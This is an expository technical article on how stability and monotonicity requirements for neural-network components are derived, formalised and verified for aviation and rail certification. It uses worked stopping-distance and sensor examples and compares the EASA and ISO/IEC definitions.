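# Stability and monotonicity requirements for machine-learning components in aviation and rail certification

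## What the two properties are and why certification needs them

Stability and monotonicity are two properties that engineers can require of a machine-learning component before it is used in an aircraft or a train. Developers fit such a component's behaviour to data, and in most published cases it is a neural network that they train once and freeze before use. Stability means that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. Monotonicity means that when one chosen input rises and the others stay fixed, the output never moves in a forbidden direction. In certification, an authority examines the evidence that a system is safe enough to operate, and accepts or rejects it. Certification methods were developed for software that people write line by line, and they give much weaker evidence about software whose behaviour comes from training.

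### A trained network as a fixed function

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple curve. The most common curve in work on verification is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a toy network with two such units, which predicts a vehicle's stopping distance *d* in metres from its speed *v* in metres per second:

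*d*(*v*) = 5 + 3·max(0, *v* − 5) − 4·max(0, *v* − 30)

The network predicts 50 m at 20 m/s and 80 m at 30 m/s. Above 30 m/s the second unit switches on and the slope turns negative, so the prediction drops to 70 m at 40 m/s. If the weight were +4 instead of −4, the prediction at 40 m/s would be 150 m. The program performs the same operations in both cases, and changing this one weight makes the network's predictions at high speed sensible or dangerous. Real networks have thousands to billions of weights, and nobody can find a bad one by reading them.

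Training is the search for weights that make the outputs fit the example data. The weights stay fixed after training. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) list what determines the output of a deterministic network: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the network, and the live input. Only the live input varies in flight, so the model is an ordinary mathematical function, however complicated, and one can prove things about it.

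*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) does not accept that starting point. It counts unrepeatable outputs among the obstacles to certification, because a model that samples its answers can respond differently to identical inputs. This is a problem for text generators, but a frozen network like the toy does not sample.

### How safety-critical software is ordinarily approved

Approval starts with the function, long before anyone decides whether software will perform it. Safety engineers work out what would happen if the function were lost or went wrong, and grade the severity of each failure. In aviation, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the grades run from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and the severity sets an assurance level from E up to A, which determines how rigorous the development has to be. Rail and industrial practice grades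 rigour in a similar way, with safety integrity levels. The level depends on the use, not the technology. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) built a small network that recognises which kind of light is wired to an aircraft computer. That function is level A for emergency lighting and level D for cabin lighting.

The developers then refine the requirements in steps. System requirements give the overall intent, high-level software requirements add the architecture and its safety implications, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. At each step the developers record which item implements which, so that an auditor can trace any line of code to the requirement that justifies it, or any requirement to its code. Engineers call this traceability. According to Luettig and colleagues, assurance for the high-level requirements may be enough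 at level D, while from level C upwards all the requirements need it.

Tests also come from the requirements. For each requirement, testers choose normal and abnormal inputs and compare the result with what the requirement prescribes. Software can pass every such test and still contain something that no requirement mentions, so testers use structural coverage analysis to find it. They run the requirement-based tests and record which parts of the code are executed. Statement coverage means that every statement ran at least once. Modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest common criterion, also requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Code that the tests never run points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) quotes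 the official explanation that this analysis supports the "demonstration of absence of unintended functions".

Full test coverage does not prove a program correct, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats even its contribution to correctness as arguable. For handwritten code, it is still good evidence of correctness, because somebody can explain why each branch exists.

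### Where this breaks for a learned model

A team can write a high-level requirement for a learned stopping-distance predictor, such as a maximum error over the vehicle's operating speeds, but it cannot refine that requirement into one for the weight −4 in the toy network, because nobody chose that weight for a reason. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting the aviation standard for machine learning, describes the low-level design as machine-developed, with no direct trace to functional needs.

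Data stands in for the missing requirements. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) calls a set of examples a pointwise and non-comprehensive specification, because it fixes the desired output only at the listed inputs. Luettig and colleagues propose treating the data as the lowest layer of requirements, but concede that a gap remains between what the developers specified and what the model does.

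Structural coverage also fails, because it becomes too easy to achieve. Suppose a programmer writes the toy network in the usual way, as one loop that applies the same ReLU instruction to each unit in turn. A single test at 20 m/s runs every line and takes both branches of the ReLU, because the first unit is on and the second is off. Coverage is complete, but the test has not revealed the fall in predicted distance above 30 m/s. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, observe more generally that one test case can give 100% coverage of a network.

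*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) finds that if each unit is instead counted as a branch, full coverage is either trivial or intractable, depending on the type of unit. Units with a smooth curve have no branches to cover. ReLU units do, but the number of possible on/off patterns doubles with each unit, so 300 units allow more than 10⁹⁰ patterns. Researchers have proposed coverage measures designed for networks, but *Utility of Neural Network Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) concludes that these, though useful in other ways, cannot give the confidence that requirements-based coverage gives for traditional software.

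Both failures stem from the fact that unwanted behaviour in a learned model has a different source than in conventional software, where it comes from an identifiable feature such as particular lines of code. In a learned model, it may emerge from the training data and appear only when an unfamiliar input arrives, according to *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, a 2022 talk abstract from the High Confidence Software and Systems Conference. Inspecting the program will not reveal this behaviour, so the evidence has to concern the function that the program computes.

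### The two properties in words

A component is stable if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. A fuel gauge's sensor always has some error, so the needle must not swing from half full to empty when the reading wavers by a tenth of a per cent. A neural network can make that kind of jump, and *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) counts such local instability as a major failure mode of learned models. The best-known examples are adversarial attacks, where someone computes a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Gariel and colleagues doubt that an attacker could alter the sky in front of an aircraft's camera in this way, but ordinary noise can also disturb the input.

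In control theory, "stability" instead refers to whether a system settles down over time. Many papers on neural networks use "robustness" to mean stability in the sense used here, while certification engineers tend to reserve "robustness" for acceptable behaviour under abnormal inputs. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, distinguishes stability, which concerns disturbances around the training points, from robustness, which concerns inputs near the boundary of the operating domain (the set of inputs for which the component is specified to work). He lists both under unintended behaviour, which structural coverage no longer detects.

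For the stopping vehicle, monotonicity means that the predicted stopping distance must not fall as speed rises if load, slope, surface and brakes stay the same. The requirement does not apply when those conditions differ. For example, a train at 40 m/s on dry rails may stop in less distance than one at 35 m/s on wet leaves. The toy network breaks the requirement because speed is its only input and its prediction falls from 80 m to 70 m as speed rises from 30 to 40 m/s. It is still quite stable, since its output never changes by more than 3 m for a change of 1 m/s. The two properties are independent, so each needs its own evidence.

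A stability or monotonicity requirement must be true of the system being modelled. Fuel consumption per kilometre typically falls and then rises as speed increases, so requiring it only to rise would force an error into the model. Where the direction is certain, a violation is hard to justify. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) consider monotonicity of paramount importance to safety for a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance, and they expect that regulators may one day require formal verification of such properties.

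### Partial specifications

Stability and monotonicity are partial specifications. Each excludes a class of wrong behaviour, but neither specifies the correct output for any input. A function that predicts 60 m at every speed satisfies both requirements, because its output never jumps and never falls as speed rises, but it is useless. Halving every output of a good predictor keeps the correct direction and makes it twice as stable, but the predictor would then give the driver of a fast vehicle only half the necessary distance. Accuracy therefore needs its own evidence, even if both properties have been proved.

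Accuracy is not sufficient by itself because developers measure it only on examples for which they have the right answer. Even if the average error over a test set is very low, the predictions may dip badly between two of the examples. Accuracy on every possible input would guarantee approximate monotonicity. For example, if every prediction were within 5 m of the true distance, and the true distance always rises with speed, the prediction for a faster vehicle could be at most 10 m below the prediction for a slower one. By the same reasoning, accuracy on every input would also guarantee approximate stability.

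The partial specifications help in those gaps because they relate the model's outputs to each other and do not require knowing the right answers. Suppose a network is monotone in speed and predicts 50 m at 20 m/s and 56 m at 22 m/s. Its prediction at 21 m/s must then lie between 50 m and 56 m, so no test is needed there to rule out a prediction of 10 m. Similarly, if testers have confirmed that the output at one point is right, a stability bound limits how far outputs for nearby inputs can differ from it. The two properties thus extend test results to untested inputs, which is the strongest reason for a certifier to want them. The tested outputs must be accurate, however, because the properties extend errors in the same way.

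### Local and global claims, tests and proofs

A local property is a claim about inputs near a given one, whereas a global property is a claim about every input in the operating domain. For example, the toy network is monotone at speeds within 2 m/s of 20 m/s, and its output there stays within 6 m of its value at 20 m/s. This local result does not establish how the network behaves at 40 m/s. The vocabulary varies here too. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* uses "local robustness" for equivalent responses to similar inputs, but "global robustness" for performing the function under abnormal or unknown inputs.

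Certifiers need evidence that the properties hold globally. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises initial guidance from the aviation authorities as requiring evidence of stable and robust behaviour across the entire operating domain, including edge cases. The first rules from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) were still a proposal in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Much of the published proof work, however, covers bounded local regions, and in 2023 Gariel and colleagues described global robustness as an open area of research.

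Testing can cover the whole input range only for very simple components. Cofer lists dense testing of the whole range as a practical option for a component with only a few inputs. But ten inputs with a hundred possible values each make 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to test at a million tests per second. For more complex components, tests therefore cover only a sample of the inputs, and the result is statistical.

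Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually by a software tool, that a property holds for all inputs in a set. For the toy network, it can be done by hand. The two units divide the speeds into three ranges, and the function is a straight line in each. It is flat below 5 m/s, rises by 3 m per m/s up to 30 m/s, and falls by 1 m per m/s above that. Because these three slopes cover every speed, they prove the stability bound. They also show that the function is not monotonic, with 30 and 40 m/s as a counterexample. A network with 300 units may have an astronomical number of ranges, which is why *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* found formal verifiers slow and limited to small networks.

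Proof is limited by size, and also because many desirable properties are hard to state formally. Gariel and colleagues give the example of a camera network that should perform well in any weather, a requirement no one knows how to write as a formula over pixels. Unlike most safety-relevant requirements, stability and monotonicity can be written as inequalities between numbers, at least where the inputs are physical quantities such as speed or temperature. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Collins Aerospace, formalises both requirements for a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical parts. To keep the proofs feasible, it replaces the global claims with local ones around the points of a test set.

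## Deriving the requirement from the system's hazards

An engineer who imposes a stability or monotonicity requirement has to show which accident it helps to prevent and why its numbers are right. The engineer starts with the aircraft or train, not the network. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the US regulator, takes the system requirements from the same development and safety-assessment processes used for conventional aircraft systems. The engineer then derives the component requirements by asking how the learned component could contribute to each hazard, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes.

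### Which failure, and which direction of error

The procedure starts with the function and its failure conditions, which are the ways its loss or malfunction could affect the aircraft and the people in it. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an aircraft emergency braking system. Its camera and neural network detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew before they enter a restricted area. The alert function can be lost, or it can malfunction by raising an alert when there is no sign or by raising none when there is one. An earlier safety assessment of the system had treated the missing alert as a loss of the function. Pai corrects this, because an alert can be missing while all the equipment is working. For example, the network may miss a sign, which a self-test that detects a dead camera will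 not reveal.

If the output is a number, the next step is to determine which direction of error is unsafe. Overestimating a bearing's remaining life leaves a worn part in service, while underestimating it only wastes a good one. For stopping distance, underestimating is dangerous. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, describes work at Airbus on a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slower, trusted model (the reference model). She treats braking distance as a special case in which "safe" means that the surrogate overestimates the reference model. Ordinary training does not favor overestimates, and one of the Airbus networks underestimated the reference model on an estimated 55% of inputs.

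The unsafe direction of error depends on how the system uses the predicted quantity as well as on the quantity itself. If the system also uses the predicted distance to set how hard it brakes, an overestimate causes needlessly harsh braking, and the engineer may have to limit errors in both directions.

### Choosing a property that excludes the error

Four kinds of property cover most of the errors that an engineer will want to exclude. The figures in the examples are illustrative.

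| Unsafe error | Property that excludes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The output jumps when a sensor reading wavers | Stability | A speed error of 1 m/s moves the predicted stopping distance by at most 40 m |
| The output improves when conditions get worse | Monotonicity | The predicted stopping distance never falls as speed rises |
| The output is absurd in a situation that engineers can describe | Output range for given inputs | If vibration is above the alarm level, the predicted remaining life is under 50 hours |
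| The output is on the unsafe side of a trusted value | One-sided bound | The predicted stopping distance is never below the reference model's |

For braking distance, the one-sided bound is the most direct choice because it rules out every underestimate. But it requires a reference model that engineers trust over the whole operating domain, and the proof has to cover both the network and the reference. Stability and monotonicity are properties of the network alone, so they need no reference model. An output range doesn't need one either, but it only helps in situations specified in advance.

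A single property is rarely enough. Ducoffe lists monotonicity as a separate requirement because safety will depend on more than overestimation. For example, a network might predict 1,300 m at 70 m/s and 1,100 m at 71 m/s, when the true distances are 980 m and about 1,008 m. Both predictions are on the safe side, but a pilot who compared them would conclude that a faster landing needs less runway. A good way to test a proposed set of properties is to invent the worst output that would still satisfy all of them. For the bearing, that might be a prediction that is smooth and falls correctly with wear but is always 500 hours too high. To rule it out, the engineer has to add a one-sided bound or an output range.

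### Checking that the property is true

The engineer next has to confirm that the real system, or the reference model, has the property. Stopping distance rises with speed, but it does not always fall with brake pressure. Braking harder shortens the stop until the wheels begin to slide, and can lengthen it after that. Suppose a vehicle needs 100 m to stop at low pressure, 90 m at medium pressure and 100 m at high pressure. A model whose prediction may never rise with pressure cannot match all three values. The best compromise is to predict 95 m at both medium and high pressure, which underestimates the distance by 5 m when the wheels slide. The requirement would then cause the error it should prevent. The engineer can avoid this by restricting the requirement to pressures at which the wheels still grip, or by choosing a different input, such as the available friction, whose direction of effect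 is certain.

Bearing vibration also does not always rise as remaining life falls. It can drop while the surfaces of a new bearing run in. *A Semi-Supervised Approach with Monotonic Constraints for Improved Remaining Useful Life Estimation* notes that the original features of its bearing data are not strictly monotonic.

Monotonicity is defined "with the other inputs fixed", which covers only the inputs the model receives. A bearing vibrates more when its shaft turns faster, even if it has not worn. If shaft speed is an input, the engineer can require that more vibration at the same speed never lengthens the predicted life. Without that input, more vibration could come from either wear or a faster shaft, so the requirement loses its physical basis.

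Varying one input at a time can also give the wrong limit when inputs change together in service. If the brakes deliver a fixed force, stopping distance is proportional to mass, so 10% more mass lengthens a 980 m stop to 1,078 m at the same speed. But a heavier aircraft also has to land faster, and the square of its landing speed rises roughly in proportion to its mass. Together, the two effects lengthen the stop by 21%, to about 1,186 m. An engineer who varied mass alone would expect the heavier landing to change the output by 98 m instead of 206 m. Engineers therefore have to vary mass and speed together to set a limit for heavy landings.

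### Setting the numbers

The figures here are again illustrative. A vehicle that brakes with constant deceleration *a* from speed *v* stops within *v*²/(2*a*). At 2.5 m/s², this distance is 980 m from 70 m/s and 1,008.2 m from 71 m/s, so a speed error of 1 m/s changes the calculated distance by about 28 m. Any model that satisfied a stability limit of 20 m for that change would have to be wrong at one or both speeds.

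The upper limit comes from the margin in the system's safety analysis. In this example, the safety engineers have reserved 50 m of runway for errors in the predicted distance, and the network underestimates by at most 10 m when it receives the correct speed. The dangerous case is an aircraft moving at 71 m/s while its sensor reads 70 m/s. The prediction can then be short by the network's own 10 m, plus the amount by which its output drops between 71 and 70 m/s. To keep the total within 50 m, this drop must not exceed 40 m. The stability limit must therefore lie between 28.2 m and 40 m. A value near the bottom of that range would leave the network's own error almost no room to vary between the two speeds, so 40 m is the sensible choice.

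If the reserve were only 35 m, the drop could be at most 25 m, and no accurate network could comply. More training would not help, so the designers would have to change the system by using a better speed sensor, reserving more runway or lowering the maximum speed.

The right limit also varies over the operating domain. Between 20 and 21 m/s, the true stopping distance rises only from 80 m to 88.2 m, so a limit of 40 m would permit a jump of half the stopping distance. The engineer can let the limit grow with speed to avoid this. Other uncertain inputs need the same treatment. If the deceleration turns out to be 2.4 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s², the stop from 70 m/s lengthens by 41 m. Adding the speed error brings the increase to 70 m, which would exceed the 50 m reserve even if the network were perfect.

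The size of the input change should come from the sensor's specification. Papers on image recognition often change each pixel by 8/255 of its range, about 3%, because people can hardly see the difference. That reason doesn't apply to a speed sensor. On a speed input scaled from 0 to 100 m/s, the same fraction is more than 3 m/s, which changes the true stopping distance by about 90 m at 70 m/s. Even for images, small pixel changes may be the wrong thing to test. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson point out in *Verification of the learned model* that for an autonomous car, robustness to image contrast is less meaningful than robustness to weather.

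A round percentage is little better as a tolerance. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, reports on an Airbus research network that predicts 81 stress values from 216 inputs describing the loads on an aircraft. With a 5% tolerance on the inputs, about 45% of the 1,000 test points were not locally stable. The slides do not derive the 5% from the accuracy of the load data, so it is hard to know how worrying the result is. The network may be too sensitive, or the true stresses may also change that much when the loads change by 5%. A tolerance set as a percentage of the reading also shrinks to zero as the reading does, but a sensor's error usually does not.

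### From a failure probability to a model's performance

Aviation safety targets are often probabilities, and Pai shows how to turn one into a requirement on a network. In the taxiing example, the crew's own visual lookout remains the main protection, so a failure of the alert counts as minor and may occur up to 10⁻³ times per flight hour. The share allotted to signs the network misses is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

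The network has 12 images in which to detect a sign. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) derived that number in the earlier assessment from inputs including a taxi speed of 15.4 m/s, a deceleration of 6 m/s², a pilot reaction time of 3 s and a detection distance of 85 m. At these values, reaction and braking take up about 66 m of the 85 m, which leaves little more than a second for detection. Conventional software then confirms the sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images.

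The system thus misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more images. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

*P* = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to *i* = 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. *P* reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be good enough for a far stricter system target. To estimate the miss rate to within 0.012, with a 0.1% risk of a larger error, Pai calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent images.

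The weak point is the assumption of independence, which Pai acknowledges is false for consecutive images from one camera. Fog that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none, so a network that misses 10% of images also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target. Pai replies that the assumption serves only to specify the requirements, and that testers must verify the component against all of them, including the target per taxi operation, using realistic, correlated images. This defence is reasonable, but it means that meeting the per-image requirement is not enough to make the system safe. Testers must still measure misses per sign, and showing a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss.

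The method does not yet cover robustness, false alarms, or networks that output a number, such as a stopping distance. Pai suggests reserving part of the permitted error rate for failures under disturbed or abnormal inputs, but leaves how to express that part to future work. The method therefore cannot yet produce a stability limit in metres.

A stability limit enters the probability calculation differently because it applies to every input in a set. A proof of the 40 m limit guarantees that the output will move by no more than 40 m as long as the speed reading is within 1 m/s of the true speed. The calculation then needs the probability that the sensor's error exceeds 1 m/s. If this happens in one landing out of 100,000, the safety engineers can use that figure directly, without a separate probability that the network will overreact to a smaller error.

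### Tracing the numbers, and where the trace breaks

The last step is to record how each number follows from the system requirement. For the 40 m limit, the record would name the hazard (an overrun without warning) and list the 50 m reserve, the network's 10 m error and the sensor's 1 m/s error. If the manufacturer later fits a cheaper sensor that can be wrong by 2 m/s, an engineer can see from the record that the limit is no longer valid. The true distance at 72 m/s is 57 m longer than at 70 m/s, which is more than the reserve.

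In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) attempt a complete trace for a network that detects lane markings for a car on a US highway. The top-level requirement is that the car leave its safe area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For a car 1.8 m wide in a 3.7 m lane, they derive that the error in its estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive images. They then model how errors build up over those images and calculate that the network's classifications must be at least 97.3% accurate.

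But the paper finally requires an accuracy of 88.9%, which permits about four times as many errors. It justifies the relaxed figure with other safeguards in the system and with validation results, but does not show how much each contributes, so this step of the trace depends on judgement. The paper also uses the 0.66 m limit to derive a requirement that the mean squared position error be less than "0.66 m", but squared errors are in square metres. A mean of 0.66 m² corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.81 m, which is above the limit. An average would also permit occasional errors far larger than 0.66 m.

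Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the general method, the full derivations and the treatment of confidence in the numbers to later work. They also concede that probabilities cannot deal with systematic failures, which recur whenever the triggering input appears. Developers have to find and eliminate such failures, which is a good reason to require a proof of stability or monotonicity as well as a failure rate.

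Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, survey the literature and find no agreed formal definition of robustness. Existing approaches often address image noise or adversarial attacks without considering the system's operating conditions. Common performance figures also do not translate directly into safety. A network with high recall detects most of the objects present, but the danger of a miss depends on the situation. For example, overlooking a speed limit sign is less risky on an empty highway than on a busy one.

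The survey also finds few concrete methods for tracing requirements into a learned model. AMLAS, a framework from the University of York for assuring learned components, does not provide such a method, although *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that, under AMLAS, safety arguments make sense only in the context of the wider system. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend attaching to each link a "satisfaction argument", a written explanation of why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one. For stopping distance, most of that explanation is the arithmetic with *v*²/(2*a*). Engineers have no comparable formula that connects the pixels of a camera image to a car's position in its lane, so the explanation is much harder to write for a network that estimates position from images.

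## Writing stability and monotonicity as formulas

The requirement "A speed error of 1 m/s moves the predicted stopping distance by at most 40 m" is not precise enough to prove. It leaves open whether the limit applies at every speed, whether the mass may be wrong at the same time, and whether a reading just above the maximum speed counts. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), whether evidence supports a claim of robustness depends on the system boundary, the protected behaviour, the operating conditions, the disturbances and the acceptance criteria. An engineer who writes the requirement as a formula has to settle each of these. In the formulas, *f* is the network, *x* its input, *D* the operating domain, ε the largest disturbance of the input and δ the largest acceptable change in the output.

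### Stability at one input and over the whole domain

The local form of stability concerns one given input *x*:

for every *x′* with |*x′* − *x*| ≤ ε: |*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ

The toy stopping-distance network, whose prediction rises by 3 m per m/s between 5 and 30 m/s and then falls by 1 m per m/s, satisfies this at 20 m/s with ε = 2 m/s and δ = 6 m. The global form makes the same demand at every input in the domain:

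for every *x* in *D* and every *x′* with |*x′* − *x*| ≤ ε: |*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ

The requirement has to fix both δ and ε in advance. If it only required some suitable ε to exist for every δ, it would be the definition of continuity. Every ReLU network is continuous, even one whose output changes by 500 m when an input changes by 0.001 m/s, so the requirement would exclude none of them.

If only a drop in the prediction is dangerous, the engineer can weaken the local form to *f*(*x′*) ≥ *f*(*x*) − δ. The same change has no effect on the global form, where *x* and *x′* can swap roles. A rise from *x* to *x′* is a drop from *x′* to *x*, so limiting all drops also limits all rises.

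The Lipschitz form, named after a nineteenth-century mathematician, makes the permitted output change proportional to the input change:

for all *x*, *x′* in *D*: |*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *K* · |*x′* − *x*|

For the toy network, *K* is 3 m per m/s. A network with a known *K* satisfies the global form for every ε, with δ = *K*·ε. However, a network that satisfies the global form for one particular ε and δ can still have a very large *K*. If a prediction climbs by 40 m between 50.000 and 50.001 m/s and is flat on both sides, it stays within a limit of 40 m per 1 m/s, but its *K* is 40,000. The jump might not matter to a pilot reading the number, but it would matter to a controller that reacts to the difference between successive predictions. A single *K* also has to allow for the steepest part of the domain, which makes it too loose elsewhere. At a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the true stopping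 distance is *v*²/5, which rises by 32 m per m/s at 80 m/s but only 8 m per m/s at 20 m/s. A *K* of 32 would therefore let the prediction change four times as fast as the true distance at 20 m/s.

### Choosing the disturbance and the limit

With several inputs, |*x′* − *x*| needs a definition. The ordinary straight-line distance adds up the squared changes, which makes no sense if one input is in kilograms and another in metres per second. Switching from kilograms to tonnes would change the requirement. It is better to give each input its own limit:

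|*x′*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every input *i*

The permitted inputs then form a box around *x*, and each εᵢ can come from one sensor's specification. At the corners of the box, several sensors have their maximum error at once. A sphere that just touches the sides of the box would leave these corners out.

A box contains far more inputs than some disturbances can produce. If the light fades, all pixels of a camera image darken together, but a box would let each pixel change independently. The lecture slides *Static Analysis for Machine Learning* (Urban, 2024) use a single variable for the amount of darkening and define all the pixel values in terms of it. A single variable can also represent a bias in a sensor that supplies several inputs.

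The output limit can be absolute, such as 5 hours of remaining life, or relative, such as 10% of the prediction. A relative limit of 10% permits a change of 40 hours at 400 hours, but only 12 minutes at 2 hours. At a prediction of zero it permits no change at all, so almost any network fails. The usual remedy is to take the larger of the two limits:

|*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ max(5 hours, 0.1 · |*f*(*x*)|)

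A relative limit also depends on which prediction is the base. The 11-hour difference between predictions of 100 and 111 hours is more than 10% of 100 but less than 10% of 111.

Many networks read a time window instead of a single measurement. One of the two networks in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) estimates the remaining life of a turbine engine from 17 features, and the tests use sequences of 30 time steps, or 510 numbers. The engineer has to choose how many of these numbers may be wrong at once. Suppose a network's predicted life falls by 10 hours for each unit increase in average vibration over 30 readings. If one reading is 3 units too high, the average rises by 0.1 and the prediction falls by 1 hour. If a badly calibrated sensor makes all 30 readings 3 units too high, the prediction falls by 30 hours. With a limit of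 5 hours, a proof that allows for only one faulty reading would succeed, but it would not cover the calibration error, which breaks the limit.

Collins Aerospace varies this choice in a benchmark for a yearly contest between verification tools. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the benchmark's stability properties cover disturbances of 5% to 40% to between 2 and 16 inputs of a network that predicts remaining life. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the benchmark.

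The meaning of "global" is also worth checking in papers on time windows. In the star-based study, it refers to 100 consecutive time steps of a recorded sequence, which is far less than every input in the operating domain.

### Stability of a classifier

A classifier outputs a category, such as "can stop before the runway end" or "cannot", so there is no size of change to limit. The local form requires the same category throughout the neighbourhood:

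for every *x′* within ε of *x*: class(*x′*) = class(*x*)

The network gives each category a score and outputs the category with the highest score. The requirement is therefore also a set of inequalities. For every *x′*, the original category's score must exceed every other category's score.

No useful classifier can satisfy this requirement at every input. If the answer switches from "can stop" to "cannot" at 75 m/s, the speeds 74.9 and 75.1 m/s are close together but get different answers. A global requirement for a classifier therefore needs an exemption near the boundary. One option is to require stability only where the correct category is the same throughout the neighbourhood. Another is to add the category "uncertain" and forbid only direct changes between "can stop" and "cannot". The band of uncertain speeds must then be wider than ε.

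Urban also applies stability to explanations of a classification. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence the result, and a change in brightness can alter this map without changing the category. An applicant who relies on such maps as evidence would need a limit on the distance between the old and new maps.

### The official definitions

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It defines stability as the extent to which the output remains the same when the inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. According to the accompanying notes, stability concerns noise, which the network should ignore, while sensitivity concerns informative changes, to which it should respond. The 2022 draft makes this distinction explicit. In the published standard, the note on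 sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs" when the changes are informative, which contradicts the definition and looks like a drafting error.

A predictor that gives 60 m at every speed is perfectly stable and monotone but useless. A sensitivity requirement can exclude it. For example, the engineer could require the prediction to rise by at least 50 m between 20 and 30 m/s, where the true distance rises by 100 m.

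ISO/IEC also distinguishes two ways of asking about stability. A closed question has a yes-or-no answer ("is the variation under this threshold?"), while an open one asks for a quantity ("what is the largest stable domain?"). With δ = 6 m, the answer to the open question for the toy network is 2 m/s at a speed of 20 m/s, because the prediction changes by 3 m per m/s on both sides. At 35 m/s the answer is 6 m/s. The stable neighbourhood is three times as large in the range where the prediction wrongly falls with speed, so a larger answer does not mean a better network. Developers can still use the open question to see how much margin they have, but a certification requirement has to be a closed question because it needs a pass criterion.

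Under the standard, engineers should also use a stability property only where the expected behaviour has some regularity. This excludes chaotic systems, in which tiny changes of input correctly lead to large changes of output. The 2022 draft adds that the property can still be used to compare networks when the regularity is hard to establish. Non-chaotic systems can also have abrupt changes in output. If the approved reference model adds 120 m when the reported runway state changes from wet to snow-covered, a limit of 40 m across that change would contradict the model. The engineer should then impose the limit separately within each runway state.

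EASA uses "stability" for two different things in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), and separates both from robustness.

| Term | What changes | What engineers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm (EASA) | The training data | Two trained models |
| Stability of the model (EASA) | The input, slightly | One model's outputs for two inputs |
| Robustness (EASA) | The operating conditions, including adverse ones | The achieved and the required performance |
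| Stability (ISO/IEC) | The input, by noise | One network's outputs |
| Sensitivity (ISO/IEC) | The input, informatively | One network's outputs |

Developers can test the stability of the learning algorithm by replacing some of the training data, adding noise or introducing labelling errors, then retraining and checking how much the new model differs from the old one. EASA also names the random starting weights and the training settings as possible sources of instability. The result helps show whether a manufacturer can repeat the training process, but not whether the frozen network in the aircraft is stable. That network may be very stable even if another training run would have produced a quite different one.

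For the stability of the model, EASA gives a formula:

‖*x′* − *x*‖ < δ ⇒ ‖*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)‖ < ε

This formula uses δ for the input and ε for the output, the reverse of the convention used so far. An engineer who copied "ε = 1, δ = 40" into it would permit a speed error of almost 40 m/s and an output change of less than 1 m. The definition does not give values for δ and ε, so the applicant has to supply them.

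Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under all foreseeable conditions. For the learned component, EASA divides it into generalisation to ordinary unseen data and robustness in adverse conditions. Adverse conditions include edge cases, inputs unlike the training data, adversarial inputs and singular points. A singular point is where a function stops being well-behaved, such as the kink in the toy network's curve at 30 m/s. Stability checks also have to include edge cases and singular points, but they compare the network's outputs with each other. A robustness check needs correct answers because it compares the network's performance with the required level.

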